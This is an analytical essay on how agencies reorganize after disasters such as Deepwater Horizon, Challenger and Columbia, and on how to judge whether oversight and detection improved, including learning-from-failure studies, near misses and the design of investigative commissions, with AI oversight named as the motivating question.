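# How institutions reorganize after a technological shock, and what that predicts for AI oversight

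## What happens after a disaster takes an institution by surprise?

A technological shock is a sudden, visible failure or surprise involving a complex technology or system that discredits the existing oversight of it. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 was a shock for NASA, the US space agency, and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 was one for the federal office that regulated offshore drilling. After such an event, a government will often appoint a temporary commission to establish what went wrong and recommend changes. Legislators pass laws and provide funding. Very often somebody also reorganizes the institutions involved, changing who reports to whom or which agency is responsible for a task. A reorganization may or may not change what people do in their jobs, and much of the dispute over post-disaster reform is about whether it does.

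The September 11 attacks and the 2008 financial crisis left the responsible institutions with much the same problem as an engineering accident would have. *Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) studies oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes side by side. Its introduction groups the 2008 crash, the Deepwater Horizon spill and the 2011 Fukushima meltdowns because each upended expectations about risk and brought criticism of the regulators who should have prevented it. September 11 fits that description too, because hijackers turned an ordinary transport system into a weapon and the agencies that should have noticed the plot lost public confidence.

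The comparison is limited because people can evade oversight and an oil well can't. Terrorists hide from the people looking for them, and a bank can move its business to wherever the rules are loosest. A reform that helps engineers spot a failing valve may therefore do little against people who know they are being watched.

### Problems, policies and politics

*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon's study of how issues reach the top of the federal agenda, gives the best-known account of why reforms pass when they do. Kingdon described three streams that run mostly independently of one another. In the problem stream, people come to see conditions as problems that government should address, because a statistic worsens, a program fails or a disaster happens. In the policy stream, specialists in agencies, universities, legislative offices and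 interest groups draft, criticize and revise proposals, often for years and with no particular disaster in mind. The politics stream consists of the public mood, election results, changes of administration and the balance of organized interests. Major change becomes likely when the three streams join, so that a problem is recognized, a workable proposal exists and politicians have reason to act. Kingdon called this opportunity a policy window. After a disaster, it is the limited period in which reforms that opponents had blocked can pass.

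The window for reform closes quickly after a disaster, which favors proposals that already exist. A new rule takes years of argument over cost, wording and legal authority. A proposal that has already been through those arguments is ready when a minister or committee chairman wants to act, and its backers (Kingdon's "policy entrepreneurs") have usually been waiting for the chance. But the proposal predates the disaster and may have been written to solve a different problem. Kingdon observed that advocates will attach a favorite solution to whatever problem is in the news.

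Thomas Birkland, also a political scientist, defined a focusing event in *After Disaster* (1997) as a sudden, fairly rare event that causes harm or suggests greater harm to come, and that the public and policymakers learn about at the same time. The timing matters because it keeps officials and industry insiders from settling the problem quietly among themselves. The event also gives groups that have long wanted change an example they can explain without statistics.

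A disaster can draw attention to a problem without improving anyone's diagnosis of it. In *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era*, Birkland points out that September 11 added little information about the risk of terrorism but greatly changed how the public perceived it. He also thinks the attacks revealed few faults in emergency management. Rescue services in New York and at the Pentagon had performed reasonably well, and the failures were in intelligence gathering, military planning and immigration control. Congress nevertheless moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) into the new Department of Homeland Security, while the FBI and the CIA, which had far more power to prevent an attack, were left out. Birkland attributes this to FEMA's political weakness, since it could not mobilize defenders. He argues that the new emphasis on terrorism left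 the country less able to handle natural disasters. But he also says FEMA's decline began before the attacks, so it is hard to say how much damage the move itself did.

### The range of responses

Reforms after a crisis take very different forms. In *Policy Shock*, Balleisen and colleagues describe a range that begins with cosmetic change, which masks inaction. Governments may also give companies stronger incentives to be careful, require more transparency about risks they had kept to themselves, reorganize public institutions, or tighten standards for operators. Wiener (2014), in *Recalibrating Risk*, a conference talk from the same project, gave a longer list that included replacing personnel, raising penalties, funding research and delegating oversight to private parties such as insurers. He noted that reorganization can mean combining agencies, dividing them, or creating and elevating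 new ones, so a government could have plausible reasons to merge agencies after one disaster and split them after the next.

Several conditions seem to affect whether a disaster leads to significant or only cosmetic change. *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014) lists how much a government had already invested in stalled reforms, how severe the harm was, whether it had identifiable villains and victims, how close to home the crisis felt, how well advocates told its story, and whether similar events kept happening. It adds that the process often takes a decade or more, so an early verdict on a reform can easily be wrong.

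Some disasters lead to no significant regulatory change. In their concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen and colleagues suggest mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as examples, and they cite the US Acid Rain Program of 1990 as a regulatory change without a crisis. They deliberately chose cases in which some reform followed, so their book is a good guide to the forms that reform takes but cannot show how often disasters lead to it.

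### The Deepwater Horizon spill

On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig leased by the oil company BP, exploded in the Gulf of Mexico and killed eleven workers. The well beneath it released about 4.9 million barrels of oil before engineers largely stopped the leak in mid-July. The regulator, the Minerals Management Service, was an office of roughly 1,600 people within the Department of the Interior that leased the seabed to oil companies, enforced safety rules and collected the government's royalties. Hardly anyone in Washington expected a spill on this scale. Offshore operations in federal waters had spilled about 121,000 barrels in the 35 years to 2009, and less than three weeks before the explosion President Obama said that oil rigs "generally don't cause spills."

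*Reform in Real Time*, by the political scientist Christopher Carrigan, recounts that the first fixes came within weeks. By the end of May, Interior had suspended new deepwater drilling for six months. In June it issued two notices requiring operators' chief executives to certify their companies' operations and requiring drilling plans to include a worst-case estimate for a blowout. A federal court blocked the suspension as too broad and later voided the safety notice because Interior had skipped the legally required public comment. Interior replaced the suspension with a narrower one, and in October it put much of the notice into a formal rule on well design and on testing blowout preventers, the devices meant to seal a well in an emergency.

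One day later Interior published its Workplace Safety Rule, which is close to a textbook case of Kingdon's policy stream. The rule required companies to run a management system for identifying and reducing hazards. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, had collaborated with the regulator since the early 1990s and already had a recommended practice on the subject. The regulator had begun preliminary work on a rule in 2006, but it took the spill to make the system mandatory.

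The opportunity for reform after the Deepwater Horizon spill did not last long. Carrigan counted articles on offshore oil and gas in two national newspapers and found 20 in March 2010 and more than 200 in May, with coverage near its usual level by August. In March 2010, Gallup's respondents preferred economic growth to environmental protection by 15 percentage points. Support for environmental protection rose during the spill, but by March 2011 growth was ahead by 18 points. In January 2012, Obama announced that he would open more than 75 percent of potential offshore oil and gas resources.

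The most dramatic reform, the breakup of the regulator, came before the inquiries had finished. The Department of the Interior's *Salazar Names Senior Interior Officials to Lead Minerals Management Service Restructuring* (2010) reports that Secretary Ken Salazar ordered a restructuring on May 13, 2010, to make inspections independent. Six days later he signed an order dividing the office into separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue. Obama's national commission did not report until January 2011. *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, from the environmental group NRDC, describes the split as the commission's recommendation, but Salazar had already ordered it. In the department's *Reorganization of Offshore Energy Agencies*, an Interior official says the commission and other outside bodies later validated the logic of the split.

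The revenue office opened in October 2010. Separating leasing from safety took until October 1, 2011, when the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement began work.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticized the new safety bureau's early years in *Oil and Gas Management* (2016). More than five years after the spill, the bureau was still investigating accidents under policies and handbooks from 2003, 2009 and 2010, although the Interior Department's inspector general had called them a risk in December 2010. The bureau's special investigations unit kept case files on paper, with a spreadsheet that recorded little more than whether each case was open or closed.

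In the same years that the government built a new safety bureau, it gave up its only body assigned to find accident trends that might warn of trouble. Interior had established an Accident Investigation Board in 2009, before the spill, to collect incident reports and analyze them for patterns. The board produced no reports and ceased to operate after the disaster. Managers at the time judged its function unnecessary and thought it enough to archive the incident reports without further analysis. The practical loss may have been small, since the board had never produced anything, but nobody took over its work.

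Things improved slowly. In February 2017 GAO added the restructuring to its High-Risk List, a register of programs that are vulnerable to waste or need an overhaul. It removed the entry in 2021, after reforms. *Offshore Oil and Gas Oversight Removed from GAO High Risk List* (2021), a notice from the trade association Energy Workforce, credits those reforms to the safety bureau. In a passage in the 10/12 Industry Report's *GAO cites BSEE improvements under Angelle*, GAO attributes some of them to its own outstanding recommendations. This suggests that a decade of outside checking produced some of the improvement that the reorganization had not.

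In an order of July 10, 2026, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, the Department of the Interior partly reversed the split. It recombined the leasing and safety bureaus but left the revenue office separate. Interior cited duplicated management and computer systems, as well as reviews that had traced the disaster mainly to operational failures by companies. *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (Northey and Stevenson, 2026) reports that leading Democrats think the merger could weaken oversight, and *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) cites similar warnings from people who investigated the regulator after the spill. The rules on well control and safety management that were introduced with the split remain in force.

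### Were conflicting missions the fault?

Salazar justified the breakup by arguing that an agency that promotes drilling and earns money from it will be reluctant to restrain it. Michael Bromwich, whom Obama chose to oversee the change, made the same argument in Government Executive's *Interior announces new structure for regulating deepwater drilling* (2011), but he also blamed a chronic lack of resources.

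Carrigan doubts this diagnosis. Interior created the Minerals Management Service in 1982 because its previous royalty collector was losing the government hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The new office kept its two main functions apart from the start. Revenue staff, mostly tax and business professionals, worked in Colorado, while the engineers and inspectors worked near the Gulf. The agency became notorious because employees accepted gifts from oil companies and had sexual relationships with industry contacts, but these scandals occurred largely on the revenue side, according to *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011), The Regulatory Review's summary of his research. The two sides had so much trouble sharing production data that, if anything, regulation hindered tax collection.

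He puts more weight on outside pressure. Between 1982 and 1995 Congress held 22 hearings with testimony from the agency that dealt substantially with offshore regulation. Between 1996 and 2009 it held one on regulation of any kind, and that one was mainly about drilling on land. Laws of the period encouraged exploration or tried to raise more revenue, and both the Bush and Obama administrations wanted more drilling. If this pressure was the cause, dividing the agency would not remove it, because the same Congress and White House would oversee the new agencies.

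Carrigan's history also suggests that a ready-made proposal succeeds only if it looks like an answer to the disaster. There were many plans to reorganize the agency before the spill, but none would have broken it up, and the most ambitious would have merged it with the office that managed drilling on land. After the spill, nobody could easily argue for giving a disgraced regulator more to do. Interior instead followed Norway and Britain, which had already separated leasing from safety.

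In practice the breakup changed little. Carrigan cites a July 2012 GAO report that found the leasing and safety bureaus still shared a New Orleans office and a computer system, and that a task force had identified 49 points at which they depended on each other. One official said staff could still "walk down the hall" to settle problems with colleagues. Carrigan calls the reform symbolic and, unusually, defends it for that reason, because it satisfied a brief public demand without locking in a structure that Congress might later regret. This defense assumes that the public's calmer preferences are the better ones, and it gives little reason to think the breakup made drilling safer.

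Carrigan shows convincingly that revenue collection was already separate from regulation, but his evidence against the conflict theory is weaker for leasing and safety. Both sat inside one closely integrated offshore program, and an Interior review board concluded in September 2010 that the emphasis on development might have come at the environment's expense. Carrigan also finds that federal agencies that combine regulation with other work perform worse on average, though he thinks the difficulty of coordinating complex tasks may explain it. The breakup may have been the wrong remedy, but if the two bureaus went on working much as before, Interior barely tried separation and the years after 2011 were not a fair test of it.

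Reorganizing an agency is neither necessary nor sufficient to repair it. Its ability to handle the next disaster depends on detection, which means noticing a developing danger in time to act. Someone has to collect the signal, recognize what it means and pass it to a person who will respond. NASA after Challenger, US intelligence after September 11 and financial regulators after 2008 all went through large and expensive reforms. Each reform should be judged by whether it made the next danger easier to notice, although detection is hard to measure. Governments now have to decide what kind of oversight to build for AI.

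## How can we tell whether detection improved?

A danger gets through if any of the three steps of detection fails: collecting the signal, recognizing it, or getting somebody to act. Suppose an agency collects 80 percent of the signals that matter, its analysts recognize half of those, and managers act on half of what the analysts bring them. The agency then catches 20 percent of dangers in time (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5). If a new law and a bigger budget raise collection to 100 percent, the share caught rises only to 25 percent. It may rise less than that, because the same analysts now have more to read and may recognize a smaller share of the signals.

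The Interior Department collected offshore incident reports but did not analyze them, so it failed to recognize the problems they contained. The Concorde crash of 2000 exposed a failure to act on a possible weakness that had already been noticed. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, recount that investigators found Air France had not made changes to the aircraft's water deflector that British Airways, the only other airline that flew the plane, had recommended in 1995.

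Collection is the easiest step for an agency to show off, because it can count the sensors it installed or the reports it received. Congress and the public can't tell from either number whether anyone understood the reports.

### Why a quiet period proves little

When disasters are rare, the absence of another one is weak evidence that a reform worked, though people often judge reforms this way. The space shuttle flew 87 missions between the fatal losses of Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. If every flight carried the same independent risk *p*, the chance of 87 safe flights in a row was (1 − *p*)⁸⁷. That chance is about 17 percent if the risk was 1 in 50, and about 3 percent if it was 1 in 25.

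Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight, but one accident is too little data to estimate the risk before NASA's reforms or to show that the reforms lowered it. At a constant risk of 1 in 50 per flight, the chance of losing at least one shuttle in the first 25 flights would have been about 40 percent, so the risk could have been 1 in 50 both before and after the reforms. NASA would have needed 149 safe flights in a row to rule out a risk of 1 in 50 at the usual 5 percent threshold, and the shuttle flew only 135 missions in total.

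A quiet period is even weaker evidence of better detection when the danger comes from people, because terrorists may not have tried anything for several years, or they may be preparing something nobody has noticed.

Minor events are more useful because there are more of them. Haunschild and Sullivan report that fatal accidents on US airlines occurred about once in three million flights, while the nine largest airlines averaged 3.1 accidents and 18 serious incidents a year between 1986 and 1996. With 18 incidents a year, a trend will be visible fairly quickly. But the count depends on what people report. If reported incidents double after a reform, flying may have become more dangerous or pilots more willing to admit mistakes.

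### What it costs to catch more

An agency can always catch more threats by treating more cases as suspicious, but this also produces more false alarms. When real threats are very rare, it produces many false alarms for each additional threat caught. For example, an agency might screen 100,000 cases, of which 10 are real threats, before and after a reform that makes its screening more sensitive.

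| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real threats flagged | 60% | 90% |
| Share of harmless cases flagged | 1% | 3% |
| Real threats flagged | 6 | 9 |
| Harmless cases flagged | about 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| Chance that a flagged case is real | 1 in 168 | 1 in 334 |

The reform adds three detected threats and about 2,000 false leads, or nearly 670 false leads for each additional threat detected. That might be worthwhile if the threat is a cracked reactor vessel and an inspector can check each lead in an hour, but it looks much worse if each lead means weeks of surveillance of an innocent person.

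Now suppose the agency has enough investigators to follow up only 1,000 leads, and they take the leads in random order. Before the reform, they get through almost the whole pile and find about 6 threats. Afterwards the pile is larger, so they get through only a third of it and find about 3. More sensitive screening has halved the number of threats caught because it overloaded the investigators. The agency can avoid this by hiring more investigators or by ranking the leads well enough that the real threats come near the top, so a reform of screening needs a plan for handling the extra leads.

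False alarms may also teach people to ignore warnings, though less reliably than the story of the boy who cried wolf suggests. In *Close encounters*, Robin Dillon, who studies risk decisions, describes research by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter on people in South Carolina who evacuated for Hurricane Bertha in 1996, which struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in their decision whether to leave. But this was a single false alarm about a danger everybody understood, so the finding may not apply to an analyst who has closed several hundred worthless leads in a row.

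### Usable tests

Checking whether the same failure recurs is a better test than waiting for another disaster. A failure counts as the same if the same step broke, whatever the type of disaster. If managers ignored engineers before an explosion and ignore them again before a toxic leak, the failure has recurred. A second explosion with a cause that nobody could have known about is only weak evidence against the reform.

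Who found the problem also matters. An agency whose own staff find a fault during routine work is detecting better than one that hears about it from a journalist, a victim or, like the offshore safety bureau, an outside auditor. But an agency may raise the share of problems its own staff find by punishing or excluding outsiders, so the total number found matters too.

Another measure is the time from the first available signal to the first effective action. It helps to time each step separately, because a warning that took a day to collect and two years to reach a manager calls for a different fix from one that nobody recorded. The average leaves out problems that nobody has found yet, which makes the agency look faster than it is. Hindsight can make it look too slow, because investigators who know the outcome can usually find an early signal that seemed unremarkable at the time.

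The remaining tests are whether the organization caught and investigated its near misses, and how much time and money it spent on false alarms for each real danger it found. All of these measures need pre-reform figures calculated the same way, which an agency that has only just started collecting more data may not have.

### Do organizations learn from their accidents?

Researchers have tried to answer this with statistical studies that follow many organizations over many years. Most of these studies measure accidents rather than detection, so they can show that something improved but not which step was responsible.

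Haunschild and Sullivan studied whether US commercial airlines learn more from accidents and incidents with varied causes or from those with similar ones. They used 1,781 yearly records from 1983 to 1997, each from an airline that had had at least one accident or incident in the previous three years. They sorted causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error and maintenance error, and measured their variety with the index −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of causes in each category. The index is zero if every cause falls in one category and about 1.39 if causes are split equally among four.

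Airlines whose past accidents and incidents had more varied causes tended to have lower rates later. The average rate was about 4.1 per 100,000 departures. One standard deviation more variety in the causes within individual events was associated with a later rate about 0.9 lower, and the same increase in variety between events with a rate about 1.7 lower. One standard deviation more past events went with a rate only about 0.2 lower. Having suffered a particular type of cause did not generally make an airline less likely to suffer it again, except in accidents with a single cause.

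One airline executive gave Haunschild and Sullivan an example of how variety in accidents might help. A pilot at his airline had an accident after taking off without de-icing the plane. Within a year, a maintenance crew forgot to replace the covers on two engines, which lost their oil in flight. The accidents seemed unrelated until the airline looked harder and found that both the pilot and the crew had been rushing to stay on schedule. If both accidents had involved de-icing, the airline might have only added a new rule about ice.

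The benefit was concentrated in airlines that flew few types of aircraft. The largest carriers seemed to learn from the industry's experience instead. Airlines with more events tend to have more varied ones (the correlation was 0.82 for variety across events), so the effects of number and variety are hard to separate. Haunschild and Sullivan also concede that pilot errors may have fallen in their data because pilots made fewer mistakes or because investigators became less willing to blame them.

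In *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, Baum and Dahlin (2007) found a different pattern in the accident costs of major US freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. When a railroad's accident rate was close to the level it aspired to, it learned mostly from its own operations and accidents. When its rate was far from that level, it benefited less from its own experience and more from other railroads'. If the same holds for public agencies, an agency that has just failed badly should spend less time studying its own history and more time studying how others handle the problem. But accident costs depend on both how often trains crash and how bad the crashes are, so lower costs don't necessarily mean that anyone noticed trouble sooner.

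The boldest claims come from rocketry. Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, concluded that organizations that launch rockets learn more from failure than from success and forget those lessons more slowly. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, the study covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, including 426 failures. Madsen and Desai estimated that after a year, organizations kept 89 percent of what they learned from a failure but only 34 percent of what they learned from a success. These percentages come from a term in the statistical model that lets the effect of past launches fade with time, not from tests of what engineers remembered.

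That model, like many in the field, predicts the next result from the running totals of past successes and failures, which makes its significance tests unreliable. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder (2017) tested this kind of model on random data in which no learning could have occurred. They generated 1,000 results at a time, each with a 1 percent chance of failure regardless of earlier results, and repeated the exercise 1,000 times. The model gave statistically significant results close to half the time, rather than the roughly 5 percent expected by chance at the usual threshold.

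Part of the explanation is the order of outcomes among attempts with the same number of prior failures. Attempts with two prior failures, for example, must be a string of successes followed by one failure, because that failure raises the total to three and starts the next group. The failure therefore comes last in every completed group, when the count of successes is highest. This makes accumulated success look dangerous in the model's estimates and accumulated failure look protective. Bennett and Snyder identify a second flaw: the running totals drift in a way that makes ordinary significance tests produce false positives far too often.

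They then studied about 112,000 liver transplants in the United States from 1989 to 2011. The usual model produced strong evidence of learning, but the effect was only about half as large as the one it produced from random data. Using a different test, they found that after a patient died within a day of surgery, the next patient at the same center was, if anything, slightly more likely to die as well. Their data identify transplant centers but not surgeons. The test also covers at most the next ten operations, so it would miss a reform that took a year to introduce.

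Bennett and Snyder do not claim to have refuted the earlier studies, whose controls and data transformations might reduce the problem. Madsen and Desai's results look the most vulnerable to it, because they depend on the two running totals. Baum and Dahlin's model has a similar structure. Haunschild and Sullivan's main finding seems less vulnerable, because it concerns the variety of causes rather than the number of accidents and uses a three-year window, which is close to the remedy Bennett and Snyder recommend. It is reasonable to believe that some airlines learned from some accidents, but the evidence does not support a general rule that failure makes organizations safer.

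The committee that honored Bennett and Snyder's paper went further, arguing in the Academy of Management's *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026* (2026) that qualitative studies are more informative on this question than large samples unless researchers correct the flaw. The qualitative studies mostly find that learning from failure is the exception.

### Near misses can make people bolder

A near miss can teach the same lesson as an accident without the harm, but people often take the wrong lesson from it. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) contrasts the responses to two shuttle incidents. NASA responded only minimally when insulation broke off and damaged a booster on Atlantis, which returned safely. A major investigation followed when the same kind of debris destroyed Columbia.

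Dillon and Tinsley tested this reaction experimentally in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). They asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a failure or a near miss in which luck had prevented failure. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both ratings differed significantly from those of the manager whose project failed. An organization that reacts this way has no reason to open an inquiry, because it believes the manager did well.

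In one of their further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same data on failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses. People who knew about near misses chose the riskier option more often. Their estimate of the probability of failure had not necessarily fallen, but the situation felt less dangerous to them. This suggests that reformers will need to do more than give managers more accurate probabilities.

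A safe outcome justifies only a little extra confidence. A single safe shuttle flight was about 2 percent more likely if the risk was 1 in 50 than if it was 1 in 25 (0.98 divided by 0.96), so it should barely have changed anyone's estimate of the risk. A near miss should usually add even less confidence, because it also shows how an accident could happen.

Expertise doesn't seem to solve the problem. Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) describes a later study by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin in which members of the public and specialists in risk and natural disasters chose how much flood insurance to buy. In both groups, people who had experienced a near miss chose less coverage, and some chose none. They were also less willing to evacuate before a hurricane.

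But how people respond to a near miss depends partly on how it is presented. Dillon distinguishes near misses that people see as proof of resilience ("the levee held") from those they see as proof of vulnerability ("the water stopped an inch from the top"). People become more careful when somebody points out how close the harm came. All these experiments gave individuals hypothetical choices, usually with little at stake. Organizations have procedures and safety staff that might correct a bad instinct, and there is some evidence from real projects that they can. According to Design World, Madsen and colleagues studied records of in-flight anomalies on uncrewed NASA missions from 1989 to 2010 and found that NASA was more likely to recognize near misses when its leaders emphasized safety and the importance of the project.

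Near misses also make false alarms harder to count. According to an article from AIHA, an association of workplace health and safety specialists, most people take a near miss for a false alarm until something bad happens. An agency told to reduce false alarms could therefore meet its target by discarding reports of near misses, the warnings it most needs.

### Lessons that responders identify again and again

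In *Lessons We Don't Learn* (2006), Amy Donahue and Robert Tuohy studied recurrence more directly among firefighters, police and other emergency responders. To find out what goes wrong every time, they reviewed official reports on major incidents from the previous two decades and spent a day with eleven senior incident managers, whose experience included the Oklahoma City bombing, September 11 and Hurricane Katrina.

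The managers readily agreed, and their list matched the reports: command, communications, planning, managing resources and informing the public. Reports on Hurricane Andrew in 1992, Oklahoma City in 1995, September 11 and Katrina all describe confusion about who was in charge. A fire chief who had worked in New Orleans after Katrina said you couldn't go two blocks without finding another agency's command post, and that nobody coordinated the posts.

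The managers said that organizations identify lessons easily but then fail to act on them, and one responder said that writing the reports "gives us the sense that we learned lessons." According to the managers, agencies write separate reports that contradict one another, and they leave out the details that would make a lesson useful for fear of blame. Attention and money have often moved elsewhere by the time a report appears, and staff seldom practice the new procedure until it becomes habit.

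This evidence is only suggestive, because Donahue and Tuohy did not formally code the reports and eleven managers are a small group. Their categories are also so broad that almost any large disaster would cause problems in them. "Communications" could appear in every report for thirty years even if radios and procedures steadily improved. A stricter test would be whether the same agency repeated the same specific mistake under similar conditions.

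The managers did give one example of rapid change. After the Columbine High School shooting in 1999, SWAT teams across the country rewrote their procedures for an active shooter within eighteen months. Fire departments took five years to establish teams to rescue their own trapped crews, and many firefighters died in that time, although many in the field already knew the teams were necessary. The managers credited the speed after Columbine to frightened parents in every community, local police who admitted they had handled the shooting wrong, and a law enforcement network that sent the new procedure to every department. The new procedures changed what officers were supposed to do on arrival without requiring a reorganization, but they don't prove that results improved.

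## How do commissions choose what to fix?

Any accident has many causes, and each suggests a different repair. Hot gas escaped through a joint in one of Challenger's booster rockets, which is a reason to redesign the joint. But managers had also launched in unusually cold weather, NASA and its contractor had tolerated damaged seals for years, and the agency had promised more flights than it could safely prepare. A commission's recommendations would depend on which of these causes it traced the accident back to.

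How far a commission goes depends partly on the evidence and partly on its design. Whoever appoints the members also chooses their expertise and loyalties. The mandate sets which questions they may ask, and the deadline limits how many they can pursue. If they have no legal power to demand documents, they rely on the people they are investigating to cooperate. If they want to be unanimous, they have a reason to leave out whatever they can't agree on.

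| | Challenger (Rogers) | Columbia | 9/11 | Financial crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the members | President | NASA, then the chairman | President and congressional leaders | Congressional leaders |
| Members | 13 | 13 | 5 Republicans, 5 Democrats | 6 Democratic and 4 Republican appointees |
| Time from creation to report | 4 months | 7 months | 20 months | 20 months |
| Evidence | Sworn testimony, much of it public | Confidential interviews, not under oath, and public hearings | Interviews, hearings and subpoenas | Interviews, hearings and subpoenas |
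| Agreement | No dissent, one separate appendix | No dissent, one later supplement | Unanimous | Split 6 to 4, with two dissents |

### Challenger: from the seal to the launch decision

President Reagan created the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident on February 3, 1986, six days after the accident, to establish the probable cause and recommend corrective action. It is usually called the Rogers Commission, after its chairman, former Secretary of State William Rogers. None of its members were connected with the flight, but many had other ties to the government. The astronaut Sally Ride still worked for NASA, and Donald Kutyna was a serving Air Force general. The physicist Richard Feynman (1987) thought he was the only member without a connection that might make him hold back.

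Those connections also brought in information. Feynman got his most famous clue when Kutyna asked him what cold does to rubber seals. Decades later, Kutyna told Popular Mechanics that Ride had silently handed him a NASA document showing that the seals stiffened in the cold, and that he had looked for a way to use it without exposing her or her source.

The commission had a good idea of the physical cause almost immediately, because engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory had told Feynman about scorched seals the day before its first meeting. After a leak, the New York Times reported that a NASA budget analyst had warned about the seals the year before, and Rogers called an emergency closed meeting. Allan McDonald of Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, came on his own initiative and told the members that the company's engineers had advised against launching below 53 degrees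 Fahrenheit. These two disclosures turned the investigation toward the launch decision.

On February 14, the commission questioned participants in that discussion. The next day, when the commission was less than two weeks old, Rogers announced that the decision process "may have been flawed" and that he had asked NASA to keep the people involved off its internal investigating teams.

The Rogers Commission named the launch decision as a contributing cause of the Challenger accident. The senior officials who approved the flight did not know about the seals' recent history or Thiokol's original written advice, or that its engineers still objected after the company's managers had overruled them. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, testified that he had told everyone about the problem with the seals, but the commission found no mention of it in the flight's readiness papers. It concluded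 that NASA's management structure let safety problems bypass key managers.

The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) reached a different diagnosis from much of the same evidence. The committee had access to the commission's entire database and held ten hearings of its own. It agreed that managers should have passed on the engineers' warning the night before the launch, but it thought the underlying problem was years of poor technical decisions rather than poor communication. Information about the joint had reached all levels of shuttle management, including in at least one detailed briefing at headquarters, and nobody had suggested grounding the fleet.

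The two diagnoses put the failure at different steps of detection. If the commission was right that the warning did not reach the right people, NASA needed better reporting lines and a stronger safety office. If the committee was right that senior officials heard about the danger and failed to understand it, a new reporting line would bring them more information to misjudge. Both accounts are partly right. The committee's explanation fits the years before the accident better, since senior officials knew something about the seals, and the commission's fits the last evening better, since they did not know about the objections raised that night.

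### How far up the chain?

The Rogers Commission was cautious about the people above NASA. In its preface, it said it did not interpret its mandate as including budget reviews or interference with Congress. It did describe the pressure of the flight schedule in detail. NASA had published a projection of 24 flights a year by 1990, but the nine it flew in 1985 had already strained its staff and equipment. Workers preparing Challenger for its last flight had taken 45 of about 300 required parts from other shuttles. The commission quoted Reagan's 1982 policy of making the shuttle "fully operational and cost-effective," but said NASA itself had failed to provide enough resources for its schedule.

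The commission also investigated rumors that someone outside NASA had pressed for the launch. It took sworn statements and found no evidence of this. But the inquiry covered only the decision to launch that day, so it could not settle whether the White House and Congress had pushed NASA toward an unsafe schedule over several years. The House committee said they had and included itself among those responsible, yet its detailed recommendations were mostly instructions to NASA.

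Feynman went further in a separate appendix, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, which reported estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle that ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. He had tested this gap himself by asking three engineers and a manager at the NASA center responsible for the engines to write down the probability that an engine failure would end a flight. All three engineers put it at about 1 in 200, while the manager eventually said 1 in 100,000.

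This survey was small and informal, but it showed that the disagreement extended beyond the boosters. Feynman also looked for the same problem in the shuttle's flight software and did not find it. Managers and engineers there communicated well and kept to their standards. His comparison was one of the few attempts to check whether a failure found after the accident was typical of the whole agency.

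The appendix almost failed to reach the other members. Feynman recalls that the commission's executive officer, Alton Keel, said he had shown it to everybody, but none of the commissioners had seen it. The members spent most of their meetings correcting wording and rarely discussed ideas. After they had agreed on nine recommendations, Rogers proposed a tenth, urging the administration and the nation to keep supporting NASA. Feynman objected that they had never discussed the subject. Rogers replied that he had telephoned the others and they had all agreed, but when Feynman called three of them, two knew nothing about it.

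Feynman threatened to withdraw his signature unless Rogers dropped the tenth recommendation and printed the appendix unaltered. They compromised by including the appendix and turning the recommendation into a concluding thought in which the commission "urges" support for NASA. A public refusal to sign would have damaged the report, so one member had considerable power to save his own findings. Without that threat, the commission might have removed them for the sake of a united report.

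Feynman suspected that the gap arose because NASA had exaggerated to Congress how cheaply and often the shuttle could fly in order to win funding, and its leaders then preferred not to hear from engineers who knew better. He called this only a theory and admitted that many people disagreed with it.

### Columbia: a board that rewrote its own charter

When Columbia broke up on February 1, 2003, NASA activated an investigating board within two hours, under a plan it had written after Challenger. The plan reserved seven seats for people who held particular posts, most of them in military or transport safety. NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, named Harold Gehman, a retired admiral, as chairman. So the agency under investigation had written the board's charter and chosen its chairman.

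Gehman and his colleagues did not think this made them independent enough. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), they asked for their own staff, budget and records, the power to appoint more members, and the right to publish minority views. O'Keefe signed a new charter on February 18. Gehman added five members, including Ride and the space policy scholar John Logsdon, who both joined a group studying NASA's history, budget and culture. He also persuaded O'Keefe to remove managers of Columbia's flight from the teams supporting the investigation. The board moved its files from a NASA database to one run by the Department of Justice.

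The board promised witnesses confidentiality because it thought people would otherwise hide mistakes for fear of losing their jobs. Witnesses did not speak under oath, and only board members and a few staff could read their statements. The Rogers Commission had done much of its questioning in public, and Feynman felt so uncomfortable about interrogating a Thiokol executive that he went home to California for a day or two. Confidential interviews probably produced franker answers, but outsiders can't check how well those answers support the board's conclusions. The board left questions of individual responsibility to NASA and Congress.

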